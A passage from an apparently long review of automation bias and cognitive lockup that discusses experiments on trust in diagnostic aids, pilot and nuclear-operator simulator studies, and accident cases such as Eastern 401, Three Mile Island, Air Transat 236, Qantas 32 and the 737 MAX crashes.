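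A location cue may be an extreme case, because a person who looks where a marker points stops searching everywhere else. But a control room display could have a similar effect if it highlighted the supposedly failed component on a plant diagram. On the ship, a pump flashing red on the diagram would draw the operator's eye away from the inlet, where the weed is.

### Trust at different levels of reliability

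People presumably check a reading more carefully when they trust the aid less. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) collected trust ratings from people working with automation that could take over decisions when time was short. Trust was higher when the automation was more reliable. It fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when a person disagreed with the automation and the automation was right. In *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, Abe, Itoh and Tanaka similarly found that false alarms lowered drivers' trust in a warning system and made them slower to brake.

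The loss of trust after a mistaken disagreement is worrying for anyone who relies on human checking. Suppose the ship's cooling pump has failed and the aid correctly reports this, but the operator is convinced that the inlet is blocked. Until someone finds the failed pump, the operator will think the aid was wrong and be more likely to reject its next diagnosis. Weaker diagnosticians will have more of these disagreements, so they could end up trusting a good aid least, even though they have the most to gain from it.

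Itoh and colleagues also studied automation that took safety actions without letting the person intervene. People continued to trust it if it was completely reliable. If it was highly but not completely reliable, they tended to lower their trust ratings, which suggests that a few errors reduce trust more when people cannot correct them.

Trust in an automated aid falls quickly after a wrong diagnosis and recovers slowly. In the second space capsule experiment, 44 of the 88 students worked for two hours and received 20 right diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. Half of these 44 had also received a wrong diagnosis at the beginning. Manzey and colleagues asked them to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. Among students with no early mistake, trust rose at first, then dropped after the final wrong diagnosis to slightly below its starting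 level. Among the others, trust fell at once, took roughly 20 right diagnoses to recover, and never became as high as in the first group. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may react so strongly to a single error because they expect an automated aid to be perfect. The paper adds that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is.

The students' behavior changed less than their reported trust. Those who had seen an early mistake opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, and they kept checking at that rate after their trust had largely returned. A manager who surveyed operators' trust would therefore learn little about how much they check. Trust is also a poor measure of an aid's current quality. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* tested an aid whose reliability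 changed as people used it, and found that its initial reliability affected trust but later changes did not. Trust declined in both groups, while people's performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability.

### Letting people see the aid fail

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among possible remedies for automation bias, so a company could start by telling its operators that the aid makes mistakes. The students in the first space capsule experiment were told this and directly warned to check, but more than two in five of those with an aid still followed its first wrong diagnosis.

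Direct experience of a failure seems to work better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, examined the effect of exposing people to the aid's failures during training. Manzey and colleagues report that people who had never experienced a failure were more inclined to accept diagnoses without checking them properly. The results of their own second experiment are consistent with this. The table shows how many students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session.

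| Right diagnoses just before the final wrong one | Aid had not been wrong before | Aid had been wrong once, at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Across both rows, nine of the 44 students without an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but it depends on only 11 people, and nearly all of it comes from the students who had seen the aid fail shortly before. After 20 right diagnoses, the early failure made almost no difference. Its effect may have started to fade, or the groups may have been too small to show a lasting effect. The students' continued checking favours the second explanation, but people can open a reading without taking it in, which makes this evidence weaker.

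The table also shows that a longer run of right diagnoses had no visible effect on whether students accepted a wrong one. Five students followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 right ones and six after five, although Manzey and colleagues had expected the longer run to make students more likely to accept it. However, both runs took place within a single session of two hours at most. An aid on a real ship might go months without an error, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory cannot reproduce the habits that form over such a period.

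Training with failures could also teach too narrow a lesson. An operator who has once seen a blocked inlet reported as a failed pump may learn to check only the pump's speed, so the trainer should vary the faults. In the space capsule, a complete check gave a clear answer, so a suspicious student lost a few seconds and kept the right diagnosis. But when the readings are ambiguous, extra suspicion may lead operators to reject more right diagnoses as well as more wrong ones, and a trainer would need to measure both.

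Another approach is to train people alongside the automation so that they learn how it normally behaves. *Shadow operator* (2023) tried this with an automatic controller for air separation, the industrial process that splits air into gases such as oxygen and nitrogen. After training, the controller was set up to make mistakes during three changes in the plant's output, and the operators had to take back control. An operator who had trained with the controller noticed the mistakes sooner than one who had not. But the fastest takeover still came 114 seconds after the mistake, partly because a wrong decision takes time to affect the plant. The comparison involved only these two people, and the one who had trained with the controller was also the better operator overall, so it is weak evidence that the training helped.

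### Making the operator enter the symptoms

A designer can also build the check into the aid. In the second experiment of *Fault management in supervisory control*, Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 students on maritime courses one of two tools for dealing with disturbances. The automatic tool directly displayed the correct action. The interactive tool displayed it only after the student entered the symptom values. Both tools gave the same advice, but students with the automatic tool took more incorrect actions.

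It is odd that students given the same correct advice made more mistakes when they did not enter the values. Entering them may have made students look at the affected subsystem, so that they understood the action's purpose and carried it out properly. Whatever the reason, the result is only indirect evidence that interactive aids protect against wrong diagnoses, because making fewer mistakes with correct advice does not establish that the students would have rejected wrong advice.

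There is some reason to think they would have, because people can open a display without taking in the number on it but can hardly type the number without reading it. Entering the flow of nitrogen might have alerted the three students who later remembered it as normal. But someone can type a value and never compare it with the diagnosis that follows. The contradiction would be much harder to miss if an aid displayed the operator's entry beside the value its diagnosis implies and marked the mismatch.

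Entering symptoms does not protect against a bad sensor, because the operator will copy the false reading into the tool and get the same wrong diagnosis as an automatic aid would give. Typing mistakes can also cause additional wrong diagnoses. The benefit of entering symptoms may not last once the tool is removed. When Kerstholt and Passenier took both tools away, the students who had used the interactive one worked through problems in a more structured way but performed no better than the others.

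The remedy also takes time on every diagnosis, right or wrong, and nobody watches the rest of the ship while the operator types. It might also encourage lockup. Schreuder and Mioch's participants were much more likely to stay with an ordinary fire when they had only one of its four questions left to ask, and an operator with one box left to fill in is in much the same position. A tool that saved the values already entered would at least make it easier to leave for the generator and come back. The designer could also require entries only before repairs that are slow or hard to undo, where acting on a wrong diagnosis has the worst consequences.

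## Simulator and workplace studies of trained operators

Most of the experiments on wrong diagnoses used students who had practised for a few hours on systems that existed only in the laboratory. Trained operators know their systems better and have learned which tasks take priority, so they might reject more wrong diagnoses and lock up less. But they may also have worked for years with automation that seldom failed, and so check it less. The studies that test this mostly use simulators and conventional automation, which works from rules or an engineering model of the equipment.

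### Diagnosing faults during a spacecraft launch

Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft*, compared two designs for handling faults on Orion, a NASA spacecraft then under development. Their eight participants were pilots qualified to fly on instruments, with 230 to 21,000 hours of flying experience. They were new to the systems they had to diagnose, so they first had about 12 hours of reading, lectures and practice, and had to pass an exam.

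Each pilot flew 14 simulated launches, seven with each design, and dealt with one or two electrical system faults in each launch. The simpler design, called Elsie, copied the space shuttle's warning system. One failed component could set off alarms in everything downstream of it, so the pilot had to pick out the message closest to the original cause and then search a menu for the checklist with the same title. The other design, Besi, used a program that diagnosed the cause from a model of the electrical system, usually within five to seven seconds. A pilot who agreed with the diagnosis clicked on it to open the right checklist.

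Pilots took an average of 24 seconds to settle on a diagnosis with Besi, compared with 43 seconds with Elsie. Half of the 19-second difference was time that Elsie's pilots spent reading the log of fault messages. Opening the checklist automatically saved another 20 seconds and needed far less software. A designer could get this second saving without automated diagnosis by letting the pilot choose a fault message that opens the matching checklist. Such a link cannot mislead the pilot about the cause, although it would open the wrong checklist if the pilot chose the wrong message.

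The pilots also had to watch a flight display on the upper half of the screen. About every 20 seconds, an indicator such as speed or altitude changed colour, and the pilot had ten seconds to touch it. Hayashi and colleagues told the pilots that this task was as important as the faults. While working on faults, the pilots missed 30 colour changes with Elsie and three with Besi.

Eye tracking helps explain the difference. When there was one fault, pilots looked at the flight display 17.1 times a minute with Besi and 14.6 times with Elsie. When there were two, the rates were 14.1 and 11.9. Each look lasted about as long with either design. If Besi had only shortened the work, pilots would have had fewer colour changes to miss but no reason to look up more often. A correct diagnosis seems to have left them less absorbed in the fault.

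The diagnosis may not fully explain why pilots looked up more often with Besi. They still did so during the first part of the checklist, when the initial diagnosis was over, and Hayashi and colleagues suspect that all of Besi's features together made pilots more willing to interrupt themselves. For example, Besi put the switches on the diagram of the electrical system, while Elsie put them on separate panels. A look lasting less than a second is also a much smaller interruption than leaving one fault to repair another. The second fault began 55 to 90 seconds after the first, while pilots were still busy, but the study gives no figure for how soon they turned to it.

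Looking up at the flight display may also have interfered with diagnosis. On 84 percent of launches, pilots returned at least once to the summary of faults while working out the diagnosis. Hayashi and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that pilots forgot some of what they had read while they were looking at the flight display. If so, switching between displays set them back slightly many times a minute, and a display that kept all the fault information in view would have reduced this effect.

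### Wrong diagnoses on the spacecraft

In two of the 14 scenarios, Besi gave a deliberately wrong diagnosis. A broken sensor reported that a properly working switch was in the wrong position. Besi's program could normally recognise a broken sensor, but Hayashi and colleagues altered it to name a fault that did not exist. Four pilots flew each of these scenarios with Besi and four with Elsie, which raised the same false alarm but offered no diagnosis.

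The pilots coped surprisingly well with Besi's wrong diagnosis. Hayashi and colleagues counted a launch as failed if the pilot did not use all the proper checklists or left the switches in the wrong positions. Pilots given the wrong diagnosis failed on one of eight launches, and those using Elsie failed on four of eight. In two similar scenarios with only real faults, pilots failed on none of eight launches with Besi and two of eight with Elsie.

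Besi's checklists may have protected the pilots. They often included a step before any repair in which the pilot confirmed a reading, such as a low voltage, to make sure the diagnosis agreed with the pilot's own view of the situation. However, the study did not test the checklists without that step.

One failure in eight is also weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true failure rate from less than 1 percent to about 53 percent. That range includes the 43 percent rate at which aided students followed the wrong diagnosis in the space capsule. Three of Elsie's four failures came from a scenario in which a real fault preceded the false alarm. The grade covered both, so those pilots may have failed because they mishandled the real fault.

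Another pair of scenarios shows how much results from four pilots can vary. The two scenarios were identical, with an inverter failure followed by a low battery. None of the four pilots who flew the first with Besi failed, but three of the four who flew the second with it did.

Hayashi and colleagues separately analysed the four scenarios with sensor failures and their matching real faults. The average times and the rates of looking up come from the other ten scenarios, which had no planted wrong diagnosis, so they do not show whether a wrong diagnosis would have kept pilots occupied with the fault for longer, as one would expect if they carried out a repair that did not work.

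### Better displays for shuttle crews

Hayashi and colleagues also describe an earlier NASA trial of improved displays without added automated diagnosis. Its participants came from the astronaut office, so they were much closer to the real operators. They dealt with faults during launch or re-entry in a realistic shuttle simulator, first with the existing displays and several months later with redesigned ones that organized information by the crew's tasks.

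In the busiest scenarios, where several independent faults occurred close together, trained crews missed 30 percent of the faults with the confusing old displays and 10 percent with the new ones. The slowest quarter of diagnoses took an average of almost two minutes with the old displays and 76 seconds with the new.

Because the old displays always came first, practice in the simulator could explain some of the improvement. But the crews had presumably trained on the old displays for much longer, which should have given those displays an advantage. A real shuttle crew would also have had help from controllers on the ground, who watched the same data, often with better software, and worked with the crew to identify which fault had caused the alarms.

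### Wrong advice about ice

Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tail stall, meaning that it stops producing enough lift. Pilots have to know which has stalled, because the recoveries are nearly opposite. They lower the nose and add power to recover from a wing stall, but raise the nose and retract the flaps to recover from a tail stall. A pilot who misdiagnoses the stall can therefore make it worse.

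*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) with 27 commercial pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 20 approaches to an airport, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four without ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do. The displays were right 70 percent of the time.

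Pilots did better with accurate information from the icing aid than with no aid, but worse with inaccurate information. In one comparison, they stalled in 30 percent of cases without an aid, 18 percent with accurate information and 89 percent with inaccurate information. Inaccurate information did more harm when it came from the command display rather than the status display, and when the icing was unfamiliar.

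At 70 percent reliability, those rates would produce stalls in about 39 percent of cases (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), so pilots would have been safer without the aid. The aid would need to be right about 83 percent of the time to avoid causing more stalls than flying without it. The true threshold may be higher, because pilots who rarely saw the aid fail might follow its mistakes more readily. Wickens and Dixon's estimate that aids become useful at around 70 percent reliability is therefore a poor guide when a wrong response can cause a stall.

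Pilots may have followed wrong advice partly because they had little to check it against. In a survey that Bragg and colleagues report, 93 percent of 386 airline pilots said they relied mainly on looking for ice. But pilots cannot always see the tail from the cockpit, and at night they may see little of the wing. The simulator shook the controls or the airframe as real icing would, but a pilot had to interpret this quickly while flying an approach. By contrast, the students in the space capsule could open readings that plainly contradicted the aid.

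Bragg and colleagues conclude that a command display may be better when a pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They prefer a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. These criteria can conflict, as in a stall close to the ground, where the pilot has no time to think and the wrong recovery could be fatal.

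A later experiment with 30 instructor pilots tested a remedy. All of them knew the overall reliability of an icing aid, and half also saw its confidence level change during the flight. That half had significantly fewer stalls, which supports the recommendation by Wickens and colleagues that an aid should indicate when its output is uncertain.

### Lockup among pilots

Pilots are taught that when they are busy they should fly the aircraft first, then navigate, then communicate, and only then manage the systems, an order that should keep them from becoming absorbed in a system fault. In *Flight Crew Task Management in Non-Normal Situations*, Schutte and Trujillo watched pilots handle abnormal situations under a full flight workload and found four ways of setting priorities. Some pilots followed the taught order, while others went by how severe each problem seemed, what the procedure said, or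 whatever event had just interrupted them. A pilot who goes by apparent severity will switch to the right fault only after judging the severity correctly, and one who responds to interruptions may switch too often.

Two simulator experiments tried to provoke lockup in pilots. In *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, 16 pilots flew a realistic simulator under varying time pressure and with varying numbers of tasks, and rated the effort each task took. The results suggest that time pressure, more tasks and greater effort all make lockup more likely. According to the paper, however, lockup can rarely be observed, which limits what an experiment with 16 people can establish.

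*Does Cognitive Lockup Depend on the Situation, on the Person* (Jipp, Möhlenbrink and colleagues, 2011) describes a scenario in which an autopilot failed during an approach to landing, and then the runway changed. Both events came later in one version, leaving pilots less time to prepare for the new runway. In that version, pilots strayed further from the specified route, which Jipp and colleagues interpret as lockup. The effect of the shorter time differed among pilots.

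These findings conflict with those of Schreuder and Mioch, whose participants did not lock up more often under time pressure. Pilots in an aircraft may behave differently because they cannot pause the flight while they work on a fault. However, straying from the route is an indirect sign of lockup, because a pilot who started dealing with the runway change immediately could still stray further with less time to prepare the approach. Measuring when the pilot first acted on the runway change, as the experiment with 16 pilots did for its new tasks, would better distinguish lockup from a lack of preparation time.

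### Emergencies that written procedures did not fit

Nuclear plant operators follow detailed written procedures in an emergency. A procedure resembles an automated diagnosis prepared in advance, because the crew takes specified readings and the results determine which steps come next. It can also fail in a similar way, by leading the crew to steps that do not suit the actual fault.

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied crews in training simulators at two plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant handled versions of two emergencies, 38 cases in total. In one emergency, coolant leaked from the high-pressure reactor system into a connected system built for lower pressure. In the other, the plant lost its usual means of removing heat from the reactor.

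In several cases, the procedures did not fully cover parts of the emergency, so following them correctly would not have been enough. Crews dealt with these parts by forming their own view of what was wrong and planning a response. An operator who only carries out a procedure, or only confirms an aid's diagnosis, has no other explanation to turn to when the given one fails.

The study is good evidence that trained crews can improve on a procedure that does not fit the situation, but much weaker evidence about how often they should depart from one, because Roth and colleagues chose demanding emergencies. The crews therefore had many chances to reject wrong guidance (d in the break-even formula) and few to reject correct guidance (f). A crew that constantly doubted its procedures might have done well in these simulations but badly in an ordinary emergency.

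A nuclear crew also has an advantage over the lone operators studied in most experiments, because one person can work through the procedure while another watches the rest of the plant and considers whether the procedure still makes sense. The crew can lose this advantage if everyone becomes absorbed in the same problem.

### Tracing bad air traffic advice to its source

An operator who suspects that an automated aid is wrong needs to find out why. An experiment at Delft University of Technology tested whether a display could help with this in air traffic control. The 16 participants were students and staff from the university's aerospace faculty who knew the display and the basics of keeping aircraft apart, but none had worked as a controller. The task was more realistic than those in most student studies.

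The automation occasionally advised a new heading or speed for an aircraft. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject the advice, after which the automation would carry it out. To judge the advice, they could open a diagram of the aircraft's possible headings and speeds, on which each triangle marked the choices that would bring it too close to a particular neighbour. Half the participants could also click a triangle to highlight the neighbour that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

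In some runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. Its triangle used the broadcast position, but its symbol used radar, which was unaffected, so the two no longer lined up. The misplaced triangle could make a dangerous heading look safe, and three of the four pieces of advice in these runs were wrong. Matching triangles to symbols was therefore a useful cross-check.

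When traffic was complex, participants who could highlight the matches identified the faulty aircraft and explained its error more often than those who could not. The difference was barely statistically significant, with eight people in each group and many measures compared. Participants who could highlight the matches did not reject significantly more wrong advice. Many people in both groups accepted advice to gain manual control of the aircraft, because in the simulator they could steer only aircraft that had received advice. They could then replace the automation's solution with their own.

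Acceptance was therefore a poor measure of whether participants believed the advice. A company that counts how often its controllers reject an aid's advice could likewise overestimate how often they believe it, especially if accepting the advice and then correcting it is easier than rejecting it.

When traffic was simple and an aircraft's position was wrong, participants with highlighting also explored more, opening more diagrams and taking longer to answer. The extra checking may be worthwhile if it exposes a bad sensor, but on a busy watch it would leave less time for other aircraft. Participants in both groups tended to finish steering one aircraft before responding to advice about another, so giving people better ways to check an aid does not by itself stop them from handling problems one at a time.

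In an earlier experiment by Burns (2000) with a simulated power plant, people noticed faults fastest with a display that kept related information relatively separate, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display. A control room might therefore need a less integrated display for detecting faults and a more integrated one for diagnosing them.

### Real alarms and unexpected failures

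In a simulator, researchers can plant a fault and know the right answer, but they also decide how many alarms arrive and what else the operator has to do. Dadashi and colleagues (2016) instead observed operators at work in a control room for a rail network's electricity supply, and recorded the strategies they used to handle alarms as they came in. An observer can see that an operator dismissed an alarm quickly because it was familiar, but often cannot tell whether a more careful check would have changed the outcome. Observation is therefore better for identifying the shortcuts operators take than for measuring their consequences.

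Participants in a simulator also expect something to go wrong. All of the NASA launches had a fault or a false alarm, and 16 of the 20 icing approaches had ice. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had airline pilots recover from a stall both when they expected it and when it surprised them. They had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when it surprised them.

PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment by Kinney and O'Hare in which surprise made an even larger difference. No pilot crashed after an engine failure that the briefing had mentioned, but only 54.5 percent landed safely after an unexpected one. The unexpected failure also disrupted how pilots scanned the cockpit instruments. A pilot whose scan is disrupted may miss a second fault without having decided to stay with the first, so neglect in a real emergency could look like lockup but have a different cause.

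Most of the simulator results therefore probably overstate how well operators would perform at work. People have a reason to keep scanning for a second fault if they expect one, and to check an aid's next diagnosis if they have seen it make mistakes.

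## What accident reports show

Unlike simulator participants, the crews in accident reports usually did not expect a fault, and their own lives were often at stake. Four well-known cases differ in whether the indication was true and whether people believed it.

| Case | Was the indication true? | Did the crew believe it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Air Lines 401 (1972) | No: a light suggested that the nose wheel was not locked down | Unsure, and kept checking | Crash, 101 deaths |
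| Three Mile Island (1979) | No: a light suggested that an open valve was shut | Yes, for more than two hours | Partial meltdown |
| Air Transat 236 (2001) | Yes: the fuel was running out | No | Both engines stopped, everyone survived |
| Qantas 32 (2010) | Yes: many systems had failed | Yes, after checking | Safe landing |

### A burned-out light on Eastern 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami with 176 people on board. The pilots lowered the landing gear, but the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked down did not come on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the flight and voice recorders to reconstruct what happened next. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the captain tried the gear again without success and told the tower at 23:34 that they would have to circle. The plane climbed to 2,000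 feet and headed west. At 23:36 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot.

Both pilots then worked on the light. The first officer removed its lens assembly, which jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer to a compartment below the cockpit, where an optical sight shows whether two rods on the nose gear line up. This was a good cross-check because it did not depend on the light. But the second officer could see only darkness, and a maintenance specialist who had been sitting in the cockpit eventually went down to help him.

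As the captain turned to give the second officer an order, he may have pushed against the control wheel. A push of 15 or 20 pounds released the autopilot's altitude hold but left the autopilot engaged. The aircraft lost 100 feet, and 30 seconds passed before anyone corrected the loss. About 160 seconds before the crash, engine power began to fall in steps and the aircraft started to descend. The NTSB thought that one or both pilots had reduced power deliberately, probably to slow down, while relying on the autopilot to maintain altitude.

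At 23:40:38 a half-second chime signalled that the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it or corrected the descent. A minute later the approach controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar display. He knew that the display sometimes showed wrong altitudes for a few sweeps, so he asked only how things were coming along. The crew replied that they would like to turn back, which he took to mean that they were in no immediate danger. The reading was correct, and he could have checked it just as quickly by asking the crew to read out their altitude instead.

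At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Seven seconds later the aircraft hit the Everglades. Investigators found that both bulbs in the nose-gear light had burned out and that nothing else on the aircraft had failed before impact.

The crew were right to check the light, since landing on an unlocked nose wheel is dangerous. They also had time, because the aircraft had left New York with about twice the fuel it was expected to burn. But the check occupied everyone in the cockpit. The NTSB found that the captain had not made sure that one pilot was monitoring the flight, and warned that crews were coming to depend too heavily on autopilots.

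### Whether Eastern 401 was lockup

SKYbrary uses Flight 401 to illustrate cognitive lockup. According to Singh, Johnston objected that the accident better illustrates distraction and failure to detect a critical problem. Cognitive lockup involves dealing with disturbances one after another, but this crew knew of only one.

The last seven seconds support Johnston. When the first officer noticed something wrong with the altitude, he said so, and the captain reacted within about two seconds. Neither tried to finish dealing with the light first. Meij's participants, by contrast, saw a second fire and left it burning while they dealt with the first.

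It could also be called lockup. Both pilots had stopped keeping the aircraft at a safe altitude, which is always more urgent than repairing a light. They had even asked for permission to fly further west so they could keep working on the light. Moray and Rotenberg's participants were slow both to look at the second fault and to repair it, so research on lockup has included delayed noticing from the beginning.

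Whichever label is right, Johnston's account is more useful for preventing another such crash. Teaching the crew to rank known faults by urgency would not have helped, because they did not know about the descent. A longer or louder altitude alert, or a pilot with no duty except to fly, might have helped.

### A misleading valve light at Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor system rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and let reactor coolant escape. The valve's light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to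 open, and no instrument on the panel directly showed the valve's position.

The system was leaking, but the operators believed it was sealed. The pressure was falling, while the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. Their training had emphasised the danger of filling this tank completely. Within about five minutes they sharply reduced the flow from the emergency pumps adding water to the reactor. The high level misled them, because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and replacing water around the core.

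Other readings pointed to the open valve. President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the temperature in the pipe beyond the valve had reached 285 degrees Fahrenheit. An emergency procedure treated 200 degrees as a sign that the valve was open. But the operators knew that a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so they were used to high readings there and dismissed these. Unlike the space capsule students who looked at a reading without taking it in, the operators noticed the high temperature but had a plausible but wrong explanation for it. More than 100 alarms in the first few minutes made it harder to pick out the important readings.

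At 6:22 a.m., after almost two and a half hours, someone closed a second valve on the same pipe and the leak stopped. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, gave two accounts of the decision. He recalled that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but also testified that the operators closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. If the supervisor did suggest it, a newcomer with no commitment to the earlier explanation corrected the mistake; otherwise, the operators may have stopped the leak before they realized there was one.

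After closing the valve, the operators still did not realise how much water the reactor had lost, so they took almost another hour to restore a strong flow of emergency water. About half the core melted. Their main error was fixation rather than lockup, because they were working on the most urgent problem in the plant but had the wrong explanation of it. A light that showed the valve's actual position could have prevented the error at the start.

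### A true fuel reading on Air Transat 236

On 24 August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board. A fuel pipe on its right engine had been rubbing against a hydraulic pipe since mechanics replaced the engine a week earlier. The fuel pipe began to leak at 04:38, according to *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the report by Portugal's air accident investigators, GPIAA.

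The automation hid the leak at first by moving about 3.5 tons of fuel forward from a tank in the tail, which delayed a message about uneven fuel in the wings by about 25 minutes. Meanwhile, the pilots noticed a strange combination of oil readings on the right engine and decided the readings were probably faulty. When the fuel message appeared at 05:33, they already had one reason to suspect the instruments.

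The captain carried out the procedure for a fuel imbalance from memory. At 05:36 he opened a valve that allowed the left tanks to feed the right engine, and switched off the right tanks' pumps. Fuel from the left tanks then flowed to the leak. The printed procedure included a caution about leaks, which he did not consider. According to findings quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-243 C-GITS, Friday 24 August 2001*, reading it might have led the crew to the leak procedure in time.

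Soon afterwards the pilots saw that they had 11 tons of fuel, 8.5 tons less than expected. The loss seemed too fast to be real. They had received no other warning of a leak, the engines were running normally, and neither pilot had encountered a fuel leak in training or in flight. Both suspected a computer fault. The captain asked the cabin crew to look out of the windows for leaking fuel. They saw none, but this was weak evidence against a leak because they would probably have missed one in the dark.

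The pilots did allow for the possibility that the reading was true. At 05:45 they turned towards Lajes, in the Azores, because the indicated fuel was no longer enough to reach Lisbon. This decision probably saved everyone on board. An operator can be right to act on an indication that is probably false. In this case, a needless diversion would have cost the airline some money and delayed the passengers, while ignoring a true reading could have put the aircraft in the ocean.

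They did not apply the same reasoning to the valve. GPIAA's figures imply that the left tanks held roughly 8 tons when the captain opened it. The left engine was burning 2.6 tons an hour, and the aircraft landed 69 minutes later. Even with the higher consumption of single-engine flight, that should have been enough fuel to reach Lajes. The captain could have closed the valve without descending, but he considered and rejected the leak procedure, partly because he thought it would require a descent to 20,000 feet, which would have left him with less altitude and performance if the fuel shortage was real.

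At 05:54 the captain changed the pumps so that both engines drew on the right tanks, to use that fuel before it leaked. Later, fuel from the left tanks flowed to the leak again. The right engine stopped at 06:13 and the left at 06:26. The pilots glided for 19 minutes and landed at Lajes, where two people were seriously injured during the evacuation. The pilots told investigators that even after the first engine stopped, they had still believed there was a computer error.

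GPIAA suggests that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, probably contributed. Poor design and training also contributed. FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew* reports that the investigators criticised the monitoring system for giving no clear warning of a leak, and called for a system that would detect a mismatch between the fuel used and the fuel remaining. The monitoring system therefore missed the leak, and the pilots had to infer it from readings that were correct but hard to believe.

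Trusting every instruction would not have saved the pilots either, because two low-fuel procedures that appeared on their screen at 05:58 and 06:08 called for opening the same valve. The handbook warned against using the single-tank procedure if a crew suspected a leak, but this warning did not appear on the screen. To judge well, the pilots needed to believe the fuel reading and reject an action the computer recommended.

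### A long series of true messages on Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, four minutes after Qantas Flight 32 took off from Singapore, a turbine disc burst in one of the Airbus A380's four engines. Fragments tore through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) describes how the monitoring computer first displayed an engine overheat warning and then a long series of other faults, each with a procedure to follow.

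The aircraft was still controllable and had ample fuel. The pilots considered returning immediately but chose to circle within 30 nautical miles of the airport while they worked through the messages. The captain flew, mostly on autopilot, and the first officer handled the procedures, which took about 50 minutes. The pilots recalled that they often checked the fuel and reconsidered whether to keep circling. A crew in lockup would have kept working through the messages without asking whether something else had become more urgent.

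The pilots doubted the computer when one message reported trouble in a hydraulic system powered by the two right-hand engines, because all the damage seemed to be on the left. They opened the engine and hydraulic displays, discussed what they saw, and concluded that the computer was probably working, so they decided to deal with the messages as they appeared. Airbus later told the ATSB that every message had corresponded to a real condition on the aircraft.

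Even when the pilots believed a message, they did not always take the action that came with it. When several messages concerned the fuel system, they decided not to transfer more fuel because they did not know which parts of the system were intact. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage. A passenger who was a Qantas pilot pointed out the tail camera view on the entertainment screen, which showed fuel leaking from the left wing. The second officer then saw the leak himself from the lower deck. His check could provide useful evidence because he was looking in daylight, unlike the cabin crew on Air Transat 236.

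The pilots also questioned a calculation that appeared to rule out a landing. They entered the aircraft's maximum landing weight and nine failed systems into a landing program, which gave no valid result for the runway. The program had added a safety margin for every failed system. When they entered the true weight, 41 tons higher, it added the margin only once and calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. A heavier aircraft would normally need more runway, and the ATSB later identified the calculation method as a safety issue. The pilots tested the aircraft's handling before the approach and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. Nobody on board was injured.

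The flight had five pilots instead of the usual two or three, because one captain was training to assess crews and another was supervising him. The extra pilots made announcements, inspected the damage and worked on the landing calculation, leaving the captain free to fly. Eastern 401 also had extra help in the cockpit, but all of it went into the landing gear problem. The ATSB thought the captain and first officer would probably have responded much the same way without the others, though they might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks. Having someone to fly, enough fuel to wait and an independent view of the damage probably mattered more than having five pilots.

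### One false signal and many alerts on the 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crews had far less time. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air sent a falsely high reading. The reading made airspeed and altitude indications unreliable and triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. It also activated an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed within 12 minutes of take-off.

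The alerts here mostly came from one bad reading, so having several at once added little evidence of several faults, though it can seem like strong evidence. On Qantas 32, a similar flood of alerts came from extensive real damage. A pilot cannot tell these situations apart by counting alerts, and needs to know which sensors each alert depends on.

In 2019 the NTSB criticised Boeing for assuming, in the aircraft's safety assessment, that pilots would recognise the unwanted nose-down movement and respond with an existing procedure. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it, so the test pilots did not face the accompanying alerts. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments consider all the alerts a single failure could produce and how they would affect pilots' responses. It also called for cockpit tools to help pilots identify a failure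 and decide what to do first. Boeing had estimated how often pilots would correct the automation (d and m in the break-even formula) under easier conditions than a real failure would create.

### Different ways for automation to fail

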